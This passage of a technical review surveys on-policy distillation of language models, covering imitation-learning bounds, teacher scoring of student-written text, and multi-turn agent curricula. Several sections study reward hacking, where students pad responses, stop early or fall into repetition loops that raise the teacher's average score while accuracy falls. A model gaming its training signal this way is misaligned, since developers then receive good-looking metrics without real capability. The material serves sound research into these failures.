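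Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this quadratic growth really occurs in some problems. For example, suppose each symbol in a sequence should repeat the one before, and the learner writes the opposite symbol with probability 0.001. After one slip, it keeps copying the wrong symbol until it slips again. Given the correct previous symbol every time, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 1 in 1,000. Continuing from its own output, it makes about 4.7 and 284. (These figures follow from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from a 2006 result by Kääriäinen.)

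DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on held-out tests.

The resulting guarantee limits the learner's extra cost to at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If one mistake can ruin everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

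Many language tasks have one outcome reward between 0 and 1 instead of a cost at every step, which makes the contrast less dramatic. A response can fail only once, so ordinary imitation loses at most $T\epsilon$. DAgger's bound is still $uT\epsilon$, but $u$ is now the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success that a single token can cause, so it is at most 1. If there is a decisive token, $u$ is close to 1 and training on the student's own prefixes brings little improvement in the guarantee. If the teacher can repair almost any mistake, the improvement is large. (The two error rates refer to different prefixes, and a small student may find it harder to keep $\epsilon$ low on its own prefixes than on the teacher's.)

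Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, tried this with web agents, which work through tasks in a browser over tens of steps. Their teacher, GPT-5.5, solved 70.9% of the tasks in one version of TimeWarp, a benchmark of websites from different eras. A 4-billion-parameter student that imitated the teacher's full responses solved 29.8%. In their method, WebKD, the teacher finds the first serious mistake in a failed attempt, then rewrites the student's reasoning and action at that step and every later one, based on the page the student saw at each step. WebKD raised the student's success rate to 41.1%.

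Most of that gain came from having the teacher write its corrections in the student's style. When the teacher used its own style, the student solved 33.0% of the tasks, a difference from plain imitation that was smaller than the statistical uncertainty. So the experiment is good evidence for the whole method but only weak evidence that training on the student's own situations is enough by itself.

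### The calculation with a constant error rate

According to a popular argument, if every token has an error probability $\epsilon$, a response of $T$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

This calculation assumes that any error ruins the response and that the model can't repair it. It also assumes that errors are independent and that their rate stays the same as tasks get longer. At 1,000 tokens, changing just one of these assumptions makes a large difference:

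| Change to the assumptions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 tokens can ruin the response | 99% |
| The model repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |
| One response in twenty has 20 errors and the rest have none | 95% |

In the last row, the average error rate is still 0.001 per token. Errors often cluster like this when some prompts are much harder than others. The formula also leaves out compounding in Ross and Bagnell's sense, because a response that has already failed can't fail again.

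A developer can't simply use the rate of disagreement with a teacher as $\epsilon$, because a student that often writes "so" where the teacher writes "therefore" disagrees a lot without making any errors.

### When imitation does not worsen with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether a longer horizon makes imitation harder at all. They study the usual next-token training on an expert's demonstrations, which minimises the negative log-probability of the expert's actions. Their measure of error is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions over complete trajectories,

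$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2.$$

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most $4R\,D_H^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the shortfall is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

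with probability at least $1-\delta$. For instance, with a million candidate policies, a reward between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough to limit the loss to one percentage point. The horizon does not appear in the formula, so this is true whether a demonstration has 100 steps or 100,000.

The proof considers whether the learner and the expert differ anywhere in a trajectory. One can follow the expert and check whether the learner would ever choose differently, or follow the learner and check it against the expert. A difference appears equally often either way, because the two follow the same path until they first differ. After that, the learner can lose at most $R$, so moving from the expert's situations to the learner's adds no factor of $T$.

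This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, in which the error rate per step stays fixed as the horizon grows. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations. If the same parameters control every step, a longer demonstration contains more data about those parameters. As the horizon grows, errors must then either become rarer per step or cluster in the same few trajectories.

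The result requires three conditions. The set of candidate policies must include the expert's (*realizability*). The total reward must stay bounded as the horizon grows, as it does with a single outcome reward. The set of policies must not become more complex as the horizon grows, which usually means that all steps share parameters, as they do in a language model. With separate parameters for each step, the bound grows by a factor of $T$.

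Experts that choose randomly, as language models usually do, are harder to imitate. The shortfall then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With a bounded total reward and shared parameters, the shortfall still doesn't grow with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with learners that had the same architecture as their experts. As they lengthened the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same for a simulated walking robot and shrank slightly for the Atari game Beam Rider.

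In their one language-like task, however, a small GPT-2-style model's shortfall did grow with the length of the completion when the number of demonstrations was fixed. The model had to close strings of nested brackets in the right order. The team's explanation is that longer strings require a more complex policy. They support this by reporting that the expert network's weights were larger for longer strings, though weight size is only a rough indicator of complexity. The explanation is plausible, and it probably makes the bracket task a better guide to long language tasks than the games are, since longer tasks are often harder too.

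Realizability is the most doubtful condition for distillation into a small student. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without it. For ordinary next-token prediction, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model in its class grows with sequence length. A more robust version keeps the growth roughly linear, and no objective of this type can do better. Other methods could in principle keep the ratio constant, but they find that this involves a tradeoff with the amount of computation. These results concern learning from the target's own text, so they don't carry over directly to OPD, where the student writes the text.

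Foster and colleagues also prove that, when the three conditions hold, no method that consults the expert on situations the learner reaches, as DAgger does, beats ordinary imitation for every set of policies. Such methods can still do much better in particular cases. In one two-step problem they construct, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but the right response to a bad first move is easy to learn. A learner trained only on demonstrations has to copy the difficult move. With DAgger, the learner can get the first move wrong and learn from the expert how to recover, which takes only a few episodes.

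In another of their problems, even DAgger needs a very large number of episodes, while a learner needs only a few if the expert reports the value of each possible action instead of just naming its own choice. The example is artificial, but teacher log-probabilities do lack this kind of information, because they give the teacher's preferences and don't measure how much each choice affects the outcome.

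### A step toward a better teacher can lower the reward

These guarantees concern students already close to their teacher. For a student still far from its teacher, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step toward a better teacher raises the reward only if the student's excess probability lies, on average, on responses with low rewards.

They use a natural-gradient step, an idealised update whose size is measured by the change in the policy's probabilities and not in its parameters. For a choice between complete responses $y$ to one prompt, let $k(y)=\ln(\pi_S(y)/\pi_T(y))$ and let $K$ be the reverse KL, which is the student's average of $k$. A step of size $\eta$ changes each probability by

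$$-\eta\,\pi_S(y)\,\big(k(y)-K\big),$$

apart from terms of order $\eta^2$. Multiplying by the reward and adding over all responses gives Agrawal and colleagues' Proposition 1 for reverse KL:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})=J(\pi_S)-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big(R(y),k(y)\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

If the student tends to give high-reward responses more probability than the teacher does, the covariance is positive, and a sufficiently small step lowers the expected reward. The teacher's average reward doesn't determine the sign of the covariance.

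Suppose there are three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | $k(y)$ | Change in probability, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −2.40 | +0.227 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.83 | −0.581 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | +0.354 |

The student's expected reward is 0.475 and the teacher's is 0.575, but the student's reward initially falls, with a rate of change of 0.227 − 0.5 × 0.581 ≈ −0.063. The update takes probability from the mediocre response and gives more of it to the bad response than to the excellent one. The excellent response has the larger log-ratio in magnitude, but the update also scales with the student's current probability, which is twice as high for the bad response.

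Proposition 2 establishes this failure with another three-response example, in which the student earns 0.275, the teacher earns 0.325, and the reward initially falls at a rate of about 0.194. The failure also occurs with ordinary gradients, not just natural ones. In the table's example, an ordinary gradient step on the three scores that determine the student's probabilities lowers the reward at a rate of about 0.023.

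If the student continues with very small natural-gradient steps and can represent any probabilities, it eventually matches the teacher and reaches a reward of 0.575. On the way, its reward drops to about 0.460, even though the reverse KL falls the whole time. The reward returns to 0.475 only after the steps have removed just over half the initial differences between the log-ratios. A student that stops early, or that can't move any closer to the teacher, may therefore end up with a lower reward than it started with.

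Agrawal and colleagues state Proposition 1 for all *f*-divergences, including reverse KL, and conclude that self-distillation with an *f*-divergence does not guarantee improvement. This is true in general, but forward KL, which is also an *f*-divergence, is an exception. For forward KL, the same formula gives an initial change in reward equal to the teacher's reward minus the student's. In the example, the reward rises at a rate of 0.1, because the step moves every probability in a straight line toward the teacher's. Forward KL therefore has the same advantage as the cross-entropy used in DistIL.

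## Teacher scores on text the teacher would not have written

A language model's next-token probabilities estimate what usually follows a prefix, not whether the prefix is leading to a correct answer. When a capable teacher scores its own solution, the likely tokens also tend to lead to a correct answer, because most of what it writes works. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student wrote. Some of the student's prefixes are ones the teacher would almost never produce, and after those the most likely next token can be a bad one.

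The repetition loop that Fu and colleagues documented is the clearest case. Suppose a student has written the same sentence six times, and the teacher gives a seventh repetition a probability of 0.98 while the student gives it 0.90. The teacher's 0.98 may be an excellent prediction, but the local update moves the student toward it. If the student reaches 0.98, the expected number of further repetitions rises from 9 to 49. The student then matches the teacher more closely at every prefix in the loop but is much less likely to finish the problem.

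This would do little harm if the student also learned to enter loops as rarely as the teacher does. The teacher's scores penalise the first step into a loop if the teacher assigns that step a low probability. The harm occurs when the student can't learn to avoid loops, or learns to avoid them more slowly than it learns to stay in them.

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Muted Distillation*, measured how much the preceding text affects the teacher's judgement. Their student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, does office tasks over many turns. In each turn it first writes private reasoning and then a visible action. They had a much larger teacher score the same visible tokens twice, once after reading the student's reasoning and once with the reasoning hidden. Over the first eight visible tokens, the reverse KL averaged about 0.10 nats when the teacher had read the reasoning and 0.35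 when it had not. An action that looks doubtful by itself becomes predictable after an argument for it. (Some of the extra disagreement may only reflect missing information, so these two numbers don't show which score is the better guide.)

### Three weaknesses of single-token scores

Fu and colleagues investigated why training was unstable in a mathematics experiment. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model built on the same model. They found three problems with the training method, which scored only the token the student wrote.

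Most tokens received a negative reward, so the few with positive rewards had a large influence on training. Some of these were filler words or short continuations that add little to a solution. The average reward has to be negative whenever the models' predictions differ. This does not in itself bias training, because shifting every reward at a prefix by the same amount leaves the average update unchanged. The negative skew does add noise, because each update uses only one token per prefix.

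The second problem is that the teacher's guidance is unreliable on prefixes the student wrote. The teacher gave high probability to repetition and to text in which the student kept restarting its reasoning. The log-ratios also varied more late in the response, with more extreme values.

The third problem is that two models can split the same text into different tokens. The student may write the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, starting with a lone angle bracket, while the teacher's first token would join the bracket to the next two letters. The teacher then gives the lone bracket a very low probability, although both models are producing the same marker. Markers that end a response can cause the same problem.

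Their fix compares the two models on a set of tokens at each prefix:

1. The student samples several responses to each prompt, using top-*p* sampling. This excludes the least likely tokens and keeps the text closer to what the teacher might write.
2. At each prefix $c$, the algorithm takes the $K$ next tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Call this set $S(c)$.
3. It rescales each model's probabilities so that they sum to 1 within $S(c)$, which gives $\hat\pi_S$ and $\hat\pi_T$.
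4. It computes the reverse KL between the rescaled distributions and averages it over all positions in all responses.

The loss at one prefix is

$$\sum_{v\in S(c)}\hat\pi_S(v\mid c)\ln\frac{\hat\pi_S(v\mid c)}{\hat\pi_T(v\mid c)}.$$

The update is still local, so it avoids the high variance of sequence-level credit. Developers can also mask special tokens to remove them from the loss.

| Model | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
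|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Sampled-token OPD | 36.4 |
| Sampled-token OPD, special tokens masked | 40.7 |
| Top-*K* matching | 41.7 |
| Top-*K* matching, special tokens masked | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Top-*K* matching beats the ordinary method by about five points, but masking alone gains 4.3 points. About three quarters of that gain comes from AIME'24, where the masked version solved eight of the thirty problems instead of three. Much of the ordinary method's shortfall in this experiment may therefore have come from a tokenization fault, and top-*K* matching's remaining lead of about one point is too small to be strong evidence for it. A second experiment, which alternated mathematics with ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, provides better evidence. Top-*K* matching raised the mathematics average from 34.8 to 41.7, while masking alone raised it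 to 36.6. Top-*K* matching also raised ALFWorld success from 90.6% to 95.3%.

The fix reduces noise and makes drift less likely, but once the student is in a loop, the repeated token will still be at the top of the teacher's list. Rescaling also makes the loss ignore how much probability the student puts outside $S(c)$. If the student puts 90% of its probability on a token outside $S(c)$ and divides the other 10% in the teacher's proportions, the loss at that prefix is zero.

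*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Only a comparison on the single most likely token was clearly worse. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning, so the two split text into tokens in the same way and reason in similar styles. A sampled-token score seems good enough when the models are this similar, and the benefit of comparing more tokens probably depends on how badly the models are matched.

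### Less useful guidance in longer responses

With the same pair of models, Li, Zuo and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Lengths of 3,000 and 7,000 gave the best results. At 10,000 and 15,000, training went well at first and then collapsed. The student's likely next tokens overlapped less with the teacher's, and the student's entropy jumped. In the 15,000-token run, high entropy first appeared at the ends of responses and then spread toward the beginning. One would expect this if the signal fails first on the longest prefixes.

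They also tested directly whether the teacher could still help. They took student responses longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and let the teacher finish. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points.

This test is more informative than a comparison of probabilities because it measures success. But responses longer than 16,000 tokens are an unusual sample and probably include many hopeless attempts. The result also shows only that copying the teacher from late positions onward brought little benefit. The teacher's token scores there may still have been right, but for training this is nearly as bad as if they were wrong.

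Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that OPD may not extend well to longer reasoning or to agents. The MiMo model in the first section nearly matched its teacher on long software repairs, which suggests that this limit is not firm, although MiMo's training also used an outcome-based term.

Whether training worked depended on the teacher as well as on length. When they replaced JustRL-1.5B with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher on mathematics, the student did not improve at all. Yet the larger teacher was just as good at ranking whole responses. A randomly chosen correct response had a higher average token score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time with the larger teacher and 73% with JustRL-1.5B. The larger teacher's scores were large but the resulting gradients were small, so they suggest that its effects on individual tokens partly cancelled out. They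 have not tested this explanation.

### Drift over many turns

Errors also compound over an agent's turns, because a household agent that opens the wrong cupboard has to make every later decision from there.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, trained agents on ALFWorld and found that the divergence between student and teacher rose from turn to turn. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters diverged further from it during training, and their success rate fell to nearly zero. Larger students learned, but their divergence over an episode started at around 1,000 and took much of training to settle at around 60.

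Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, similarly found that the teacher's perplexity on the student's tokens rose with each turn, and that another hundred steps of training barely lowered it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so it is high when the teacher assigns the student's tokens low probability.

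Both teams interpret these trends as the teacher becoming less reliable, but the trends are also consistent with a teacher correctly giving lower scores to increasingly bad output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the student might be failing to imitate the teacher. Low perplexity also doesn't prove that the guidance is good, since a repetition loop would have very low perplexity. Both teams tested the more important question of whether keeping the student to text more familiar to the teacher makes it succeed more often.

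Wang, Zhang and colleagues used two curricula. In the first, the student plays only the opening turns of a task. It starts with one turn and gets another every two training steps, reaching ALFWorld's limit of 30 turns at step 58. In the second, the teacher's recorded actions from a task it has already solved take the agent close to the end, and the student plays the rest. The student's starting point gradually moves back to the beginning of the task. Only the student's turns count toward the loss. The table shows success rates in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5 student, with a teacher trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning.

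| Training | 3B, familiar rooms | 3B, new rooms | 7B, familiar rooms | 7B, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OPD | 65.7 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Opening turns first | 81.4 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Final turns first | 77.9 | 70.9 | 86.4 | 77.6 |
| Teacher | 85.7 | 76.9 | 85.7 | 76.9 |

They also selected 121 tasks that the teacher had failed in all ten attempts. The 7B student solved 20.7% of these after the final-turns-first curriculum, while the teacher solved 6.6% in the evaluation. Selecting tasks the teacher had failed biases this comparison against it, so the better comparison is with ordinary OPD, which reached 13.2%.

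The most dramatic result, the collapse of ordinary OPD on ALFWorld, is less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had a success rate of 0.3% after ordinary OPD and about 24–25% with either curriculum. Li, Zheng and colleagues used the same software framework, a student of the same size and a similar teacher, but their ordinary OPD reached 23.6%, and their version of the opening-turns curriculum reached 27.9%. The curriculum results are roughly similar but the baselines are very different, so the collapse probably depended on some detail of the set-up and not just on the number of turns.

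The method that Li, Zheng and colleagues propose, Guided-OPD, lets the teacher write some of the turns. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student with probability $1-\beta$. The value of $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, and the student acts alone after that. Turns written by the student use the reverse KL, and turns written by the teacher use the forward KL, so that the student learns to cover what the teacher demonstrates. (DAgger also allowed the expert and the learner to share control in this way.)

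Across three students and three benchmarks, the average success rate was 25.5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary OPD, and a partial-credit score was 21.1% higher. The absolute gains were about four percentage points. The 4-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.4%, compared with the teacher's 27.7%.

One ablation, with the 1.7-billion-parameter student, is more interesting than the headline figures. It kept $\beta$ fixed throughout training:

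| Chance that the teacher writes a turn | Score with partial credit | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary OPD) | 32.3 | 16.1 |
| 0.25 throughout | 34.4 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 throughout | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 throughout | 35.9 | 14.8 |
| Falling from 1 to 0 | 37.9 | 19.9 |

Larger fixed shares of help from the teacher improved the partial score but left the success rate unchanged or lowered it. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the student learned to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but had too little practice at recovering without help. The teacher's signal is better on prefixes familiar to the teacher, but the student still has to learn on the prefixes it will encounter when it works alone.

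### Padding, early stopping and collapse

The teacher's leniency toward predictable text can also change how long the student's responses are. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, describe two ways in which length can improve the average token score without improving the answer. Let $a_t$ be the log-ratio reward at position $t$, and suppose the real reasoning ends at position $T_0$ with a negative total $A$. If the student adds filler with an average score of $\bar a_{\text{filler}}$ until position $T$, the average over the response becomes

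$$\bar a=\frac{A}{T}+\frac{T-T_0}{T}\,\bar a_{\text{filler}}.$$

For example, 1,000 tokens of bad reasoning with a total score of −500 average −0.5 per token. Adding 9,000 tokens of filler that score −0.001 each improves the average to about −0.05, although the total falls slightly to −509.

The student can also do the opposite and stop early. It writes a safe opening that the teacher scores well, such as a restatement of the problem, and ends the response before any risky reasoning. This works only if the stop token is not heavily penalized. If the teacher gave that token a probability of one in a million, the penalty would normally be nearly 14 nats. Incompatible end markers, the third problem that Fu and colleagues identified, are one way this penalty could disappear.

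Wang, Wang and colleagues observed both patterns. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's responses grew until they reached the length limit before giving a final answer. In another, the student eventually wrote only very short, safe responses. The average score rose in both runs while accuracy fell.

The formula explains why the training curves looked good but doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A local update credits each token only with its own score, so it doesn't directly reward the student for diluting earlier mistakes with extra tokens. The behaviour more likely arises as in the loop example, where the update moves the student closer to a teacher that assigns high probability to further repetition. If the loss is averaged over each response, padding also reduces the weight of the tokens where the reasoning went wrong.

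*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the teacher's scores cause this. It compares a successful run, which used JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, with a run in which a Qwen3-4B teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The loss converged smoothly in both. The table describes the second run's responses to competition mathematics problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

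| Model | Accuracy (%) | Responses that hit the limit (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Before any training, they ranked the student's responses by the average score the teacher gave them. JustRL-1.5B favoured correct and relatively short responses. The Qwen3-4B teacher favoured overlong, repetitive ones, which it almost never writes itself. Training then made each student more likely to write what its teacher had favoured. Cui and colleagues call the second case reward hacking, the usual name for behaviour that earns a high training reward without achieving what the developer wanted. (Accuracy did rise slightly, from almost nothing, so the student learned something useful along with the bad habits.)

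They then kept the same teacher but changed which text it scored. Excluding responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Imitation training before OPD also helped, because the student then started with better responses. The teacher was therefore usable as long as it didn't have to score the student's worst text.

A milder version of the problem can occur in students that otherwise improve. Zhang and colleagues trained an office agent with ordinary OPD, and its token use rose from 24,400 to 36,000 per task, even though its teacher needed only 19,900. The increase in its private reasoning came from tokens to which the teacher and student gave nearly the same probability, which training hardly affects. Tokens with a log-ratio within 0.05 of zero rose from 157 to 271 per turn, while the rest stayed near 100. When the teacher had to continue the student's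 half-finished thought, it prolonged the thought, and the probability it gave to words such as "wait" and "actually" roughly doubled.

Their remedy is to remove the reasoning from the teacher's input and train only on the visible tokens. On the same benchmark, this reduced the student's output to 15,600 tokens per task, and its success rate was 37.7%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary OPD. On spreadsheet tasks, output fell by 53% and success rose from 55.5% to 60.3%. When they trained only on the visible tokens but kept the reasoning in the teacher's input, success on the first benchmark was 32.0% and the student used 26,800 tokens per task. So most of the benefit came from changing the teacher's input. The teacher disagreed more when the reasoning was removed, and the added disagreement was evidently useful for training.

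Wang, Wang and colleagues instead limit the size of each token's reward, by cutting it off at fixed bounds or by replacing a reward $r$ with $\operatorname{sign}(r)\ln(1+|r|)$. The second method turns −10 into about −2.4 but leaves −0.1 almost unchanged. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the base student's average over seven benchmarks was 28.1 after ordinary OPD, 28.6 with the cut-off and 30.4 with the logarithm. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter teacher, the three averages were 26.7, 28.1 and 26.8. Both methods shrink extreme scores without changing their sign, so neither can correct a teacher that gives higher scores to the wrong text.

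### The sense in which reverse KL is "unhackable"

Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models. It meant that low KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". Whether the collapses above refute this claim depends on which KL one means.

For the divergence over whole responses, the claim holds, because only a student that matches the teacher exactly can bring the total to zero. A collapsed student can't hide from this measure. The divergence over whole responses is at least as large as the divergence for any single event, such as hitting the length limit. For the student and teacher that Cui and colleagues tested, that is

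$$0.994\ln\frac{0.994}{0.021}+0.006\ln\frac{0.006}{0.979}\approx 3.8\text{ nats}.$$

But the student's responses averaged about 8,160 tokens. Spread over that length, 3.8 nats is less than 0.0005 nats per token, which would look like nearly perfect agreement on a training chart. The 3.8 figure is only a lower bound, and the true divergence may be much higher. Dividing by length therefore lets a long enough response bring the average, but not the total, close to zero if the teacher assigns high probability to most of its tokens.

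The teacher's predictions also depend on the text it is given. The Qwen3-4B teacher almost never writes a loop when given only the problem, but it may well continue a loop that is already in the prefix. The local update uses only the teacher's predictions from the existing text, one prefix at a time, and a high probability there means that the token is expected, which doesn't make it desirable.

The claim also doesn't rule out harm from a teacher whose approach doesn't suit the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained JustRL-1.5B with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. The student lost almost all its gains from reinforcement learning and fell to roughly the level of its earlier version. Using that earlier version as the teacher gave nearly the same result. Agrawal and colleagues had proved that a small step toward a better teacher can lower the reward, and in this experiment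 a whole training run lowered it.

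## Whether agreement with the teacher marks the right steps

Thinking Machines Lab describes on-policy distillation as punishing the mistakes that led to a wrong answer while reinforcing the steps the student got right. If so, the teacher should mostly agree with the student's good steps and disagree with its mistakes. In 2026 several research groups tested this, some by comparing token scores with final answers and others by replacing the student's tokens and checking whether the answer improved.

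### Agreement on failed responses

*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) sorts tokens by whether the teacher agreed with them and whether the response ended in the right answer. The teacher was Qwen3-32B. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,024 responses in eight batches, each with 32 mathematics problems and four responses per problem.

The log-ratio $k_t$ of a single token can be negative, so Ma converts it into

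$$\delta_t=e^{-k_t}-1+k_t,$$

which is never negative and has the same average, the reverse KL. A token counts as agreement if $\delta_t$ is at most 0.15. This means that the teacher's probability for the token is between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's. The table gives the share of all tokens in each category, with Ma's names for them.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
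| Teacher agrees | 24.58% (safe imitation) | 67.84% (agreement-on-failure) |
| Teacher disagrees | 1.61% (productive divergence) | 5.96% (harmful divergence) |

In responses that fail, the teacher agrees with two thirds of the tokens. The share was 67.68% with a Qwen2.5 student and teacher. When Ma varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.25 in smaller reruns, it stayed between 68% and 75%.

Ma found that about 68% of all tokens were in wrong responses but had the teacher's agreement. This sounds worse than it is, because we would expect almost the same share if agreement had nothing to do with the outcome. The student answered only 36% of the problems correctly, and its wrong responses were 1.6 times as long as its correct ones, so 74% of all tokens came from wrong responses. The teacher agreed with 92% of all tokens, and 92% of 74% is about 68%. The rate of disagreement is more informative,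 and it was 8.1% in wrong responses and 6.1% in correct ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but a single token's score is very weak evidence of whether the response is correct.

The teacher was also barely better than the student on these problems, with 38% of its attempts correct, so one wouldn't expect it to disagree with most of the student's failures. Ma therefore repeated the analysis on the 1,033 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. On this subset, the student's accuracy was higher, at 86.91%, and agreement-on-failure was lower, at 14.76% of tokens. But only 16% of tokens now came from wrong responses, and the teacher still agreed with 93% of those tokens.

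Even an ideal teacher would produce a result like this. As in the earlier arithmetic example, the steps after a wrong choice often follow naturally from it. If a 1,000-token response contains one wrong choice and the teacher disagrees only with that token, 99.9% of the tokens still count as agreement-on-failure. The size of this category therefore shows that the teacher agrees with most of the tokens in the failed responses used for training, but not whether the teacher missed the error.

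*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher's most likely tokens before and during such stretches of agreement. Before the agreement, they include many equation terms and words that mark steps of reasoning, while during it they are more often fragments that continue the surface wording. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from word clouds, but it fits the earlier finding that teachers often agree with a token because it is predictable.

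### Why divergence and outcome together don't locate the error

The teacher's score and the final result together may not be enough to find the error. Ma considers rules that set a token's training weight from $\delta_t$ and the outcome alone. Any such rule must give the same weight to two tokens with the same values. In the failed arithmetic response, "First" comes before the mistake and "21" comes after it, but no such rule can treat them differently because both have low divergence and a wrong outcome.

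Looking only at high-divergence tokens narrows the search, but not enough. At Ma's rates, an average wrong response of 1,270 tokens still contains about 100 of them, and an average correct response of 793 tokens contains about 50.

This limit applies to rules that consider one response at a time. The outcome of a single response can't show where an error occurred either, but reinforcement learning on outcomes works because, over many responses, choices that tend to lead to success get more credit. Ma doesn't claim an impossibility theorem, and names three kinds of information that could help: correctness labels for each step, the teacher's continuations of the student's prefixes, and comparisons that find where correct and wrong responses diverge.

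Ma also trained students in three ways, for 150 steps and with two random seeds each.

| Treatment of failed responses | Final accuracy (%) | Agreement-on-failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on them as usual | 76.17 | 28.29 |
| Leave them out | 75.20 | 27.48 |
| Leave them out, and make correct responses likelier relative to wrong ones | 76.95 | 33.36 |

The validation set had 512 problems, so sampling error is around two points and the experiment can't rank the methods. Agreement-on-failure is also a questionable target because a student could reduce it just by making its wrong answers shorter.

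Leaving out failed responses made little difference here, but it reduced accuracy much more in an experiment in *TISD* (2026), a paper on self-distillation for programming. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 48.0% accuracy when trained on all its responses and 37.2% when trained only on the successful ones. The teacher was privileged, and its extra information probably made its feedback on failed attempts more useful.

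### Replacing one token

These counts don't show whether the student would have done better by following the teacher where the two disagreed. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* by changing the student's tokens during generation. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher.

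They looked at *forks*, positions where the two models give the highest probability to different next tokens. Forks made up 13.9% of positions in the student's responses to 1,000 mathematics problems. The 20% of positions with the highest reverse KL accounted for 94% of the loss. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, found similar concentration in another pair of Qwen3 models, where the 10% of tokens with the largest absolute log-ratios accounted for 74.6% of the summed gradient sizes. Since a small minority of positions drives most of the training, it matters a lot whether they are the right ones.

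For the one-token experiment, Li, Hou and colleagues chose ten problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts and the student in none. At each of about 5,900 forks in the student's 40 failed responses, they replaced the student's token with one sampled from the teacher and let the student write the rest. For comparison, they let the student continue from the same prefix without help.

The replacement raised the success rate from 9.91% to 11.31%, a gain of 1.41 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 2.15. The gain grew quickly when the teacher wrote more:

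| Length of the teacher's text | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.41 |
| 16 tokens | 3.25 |
| 128 tokens | 16.51 |
| Rest of the response | 79.68 |

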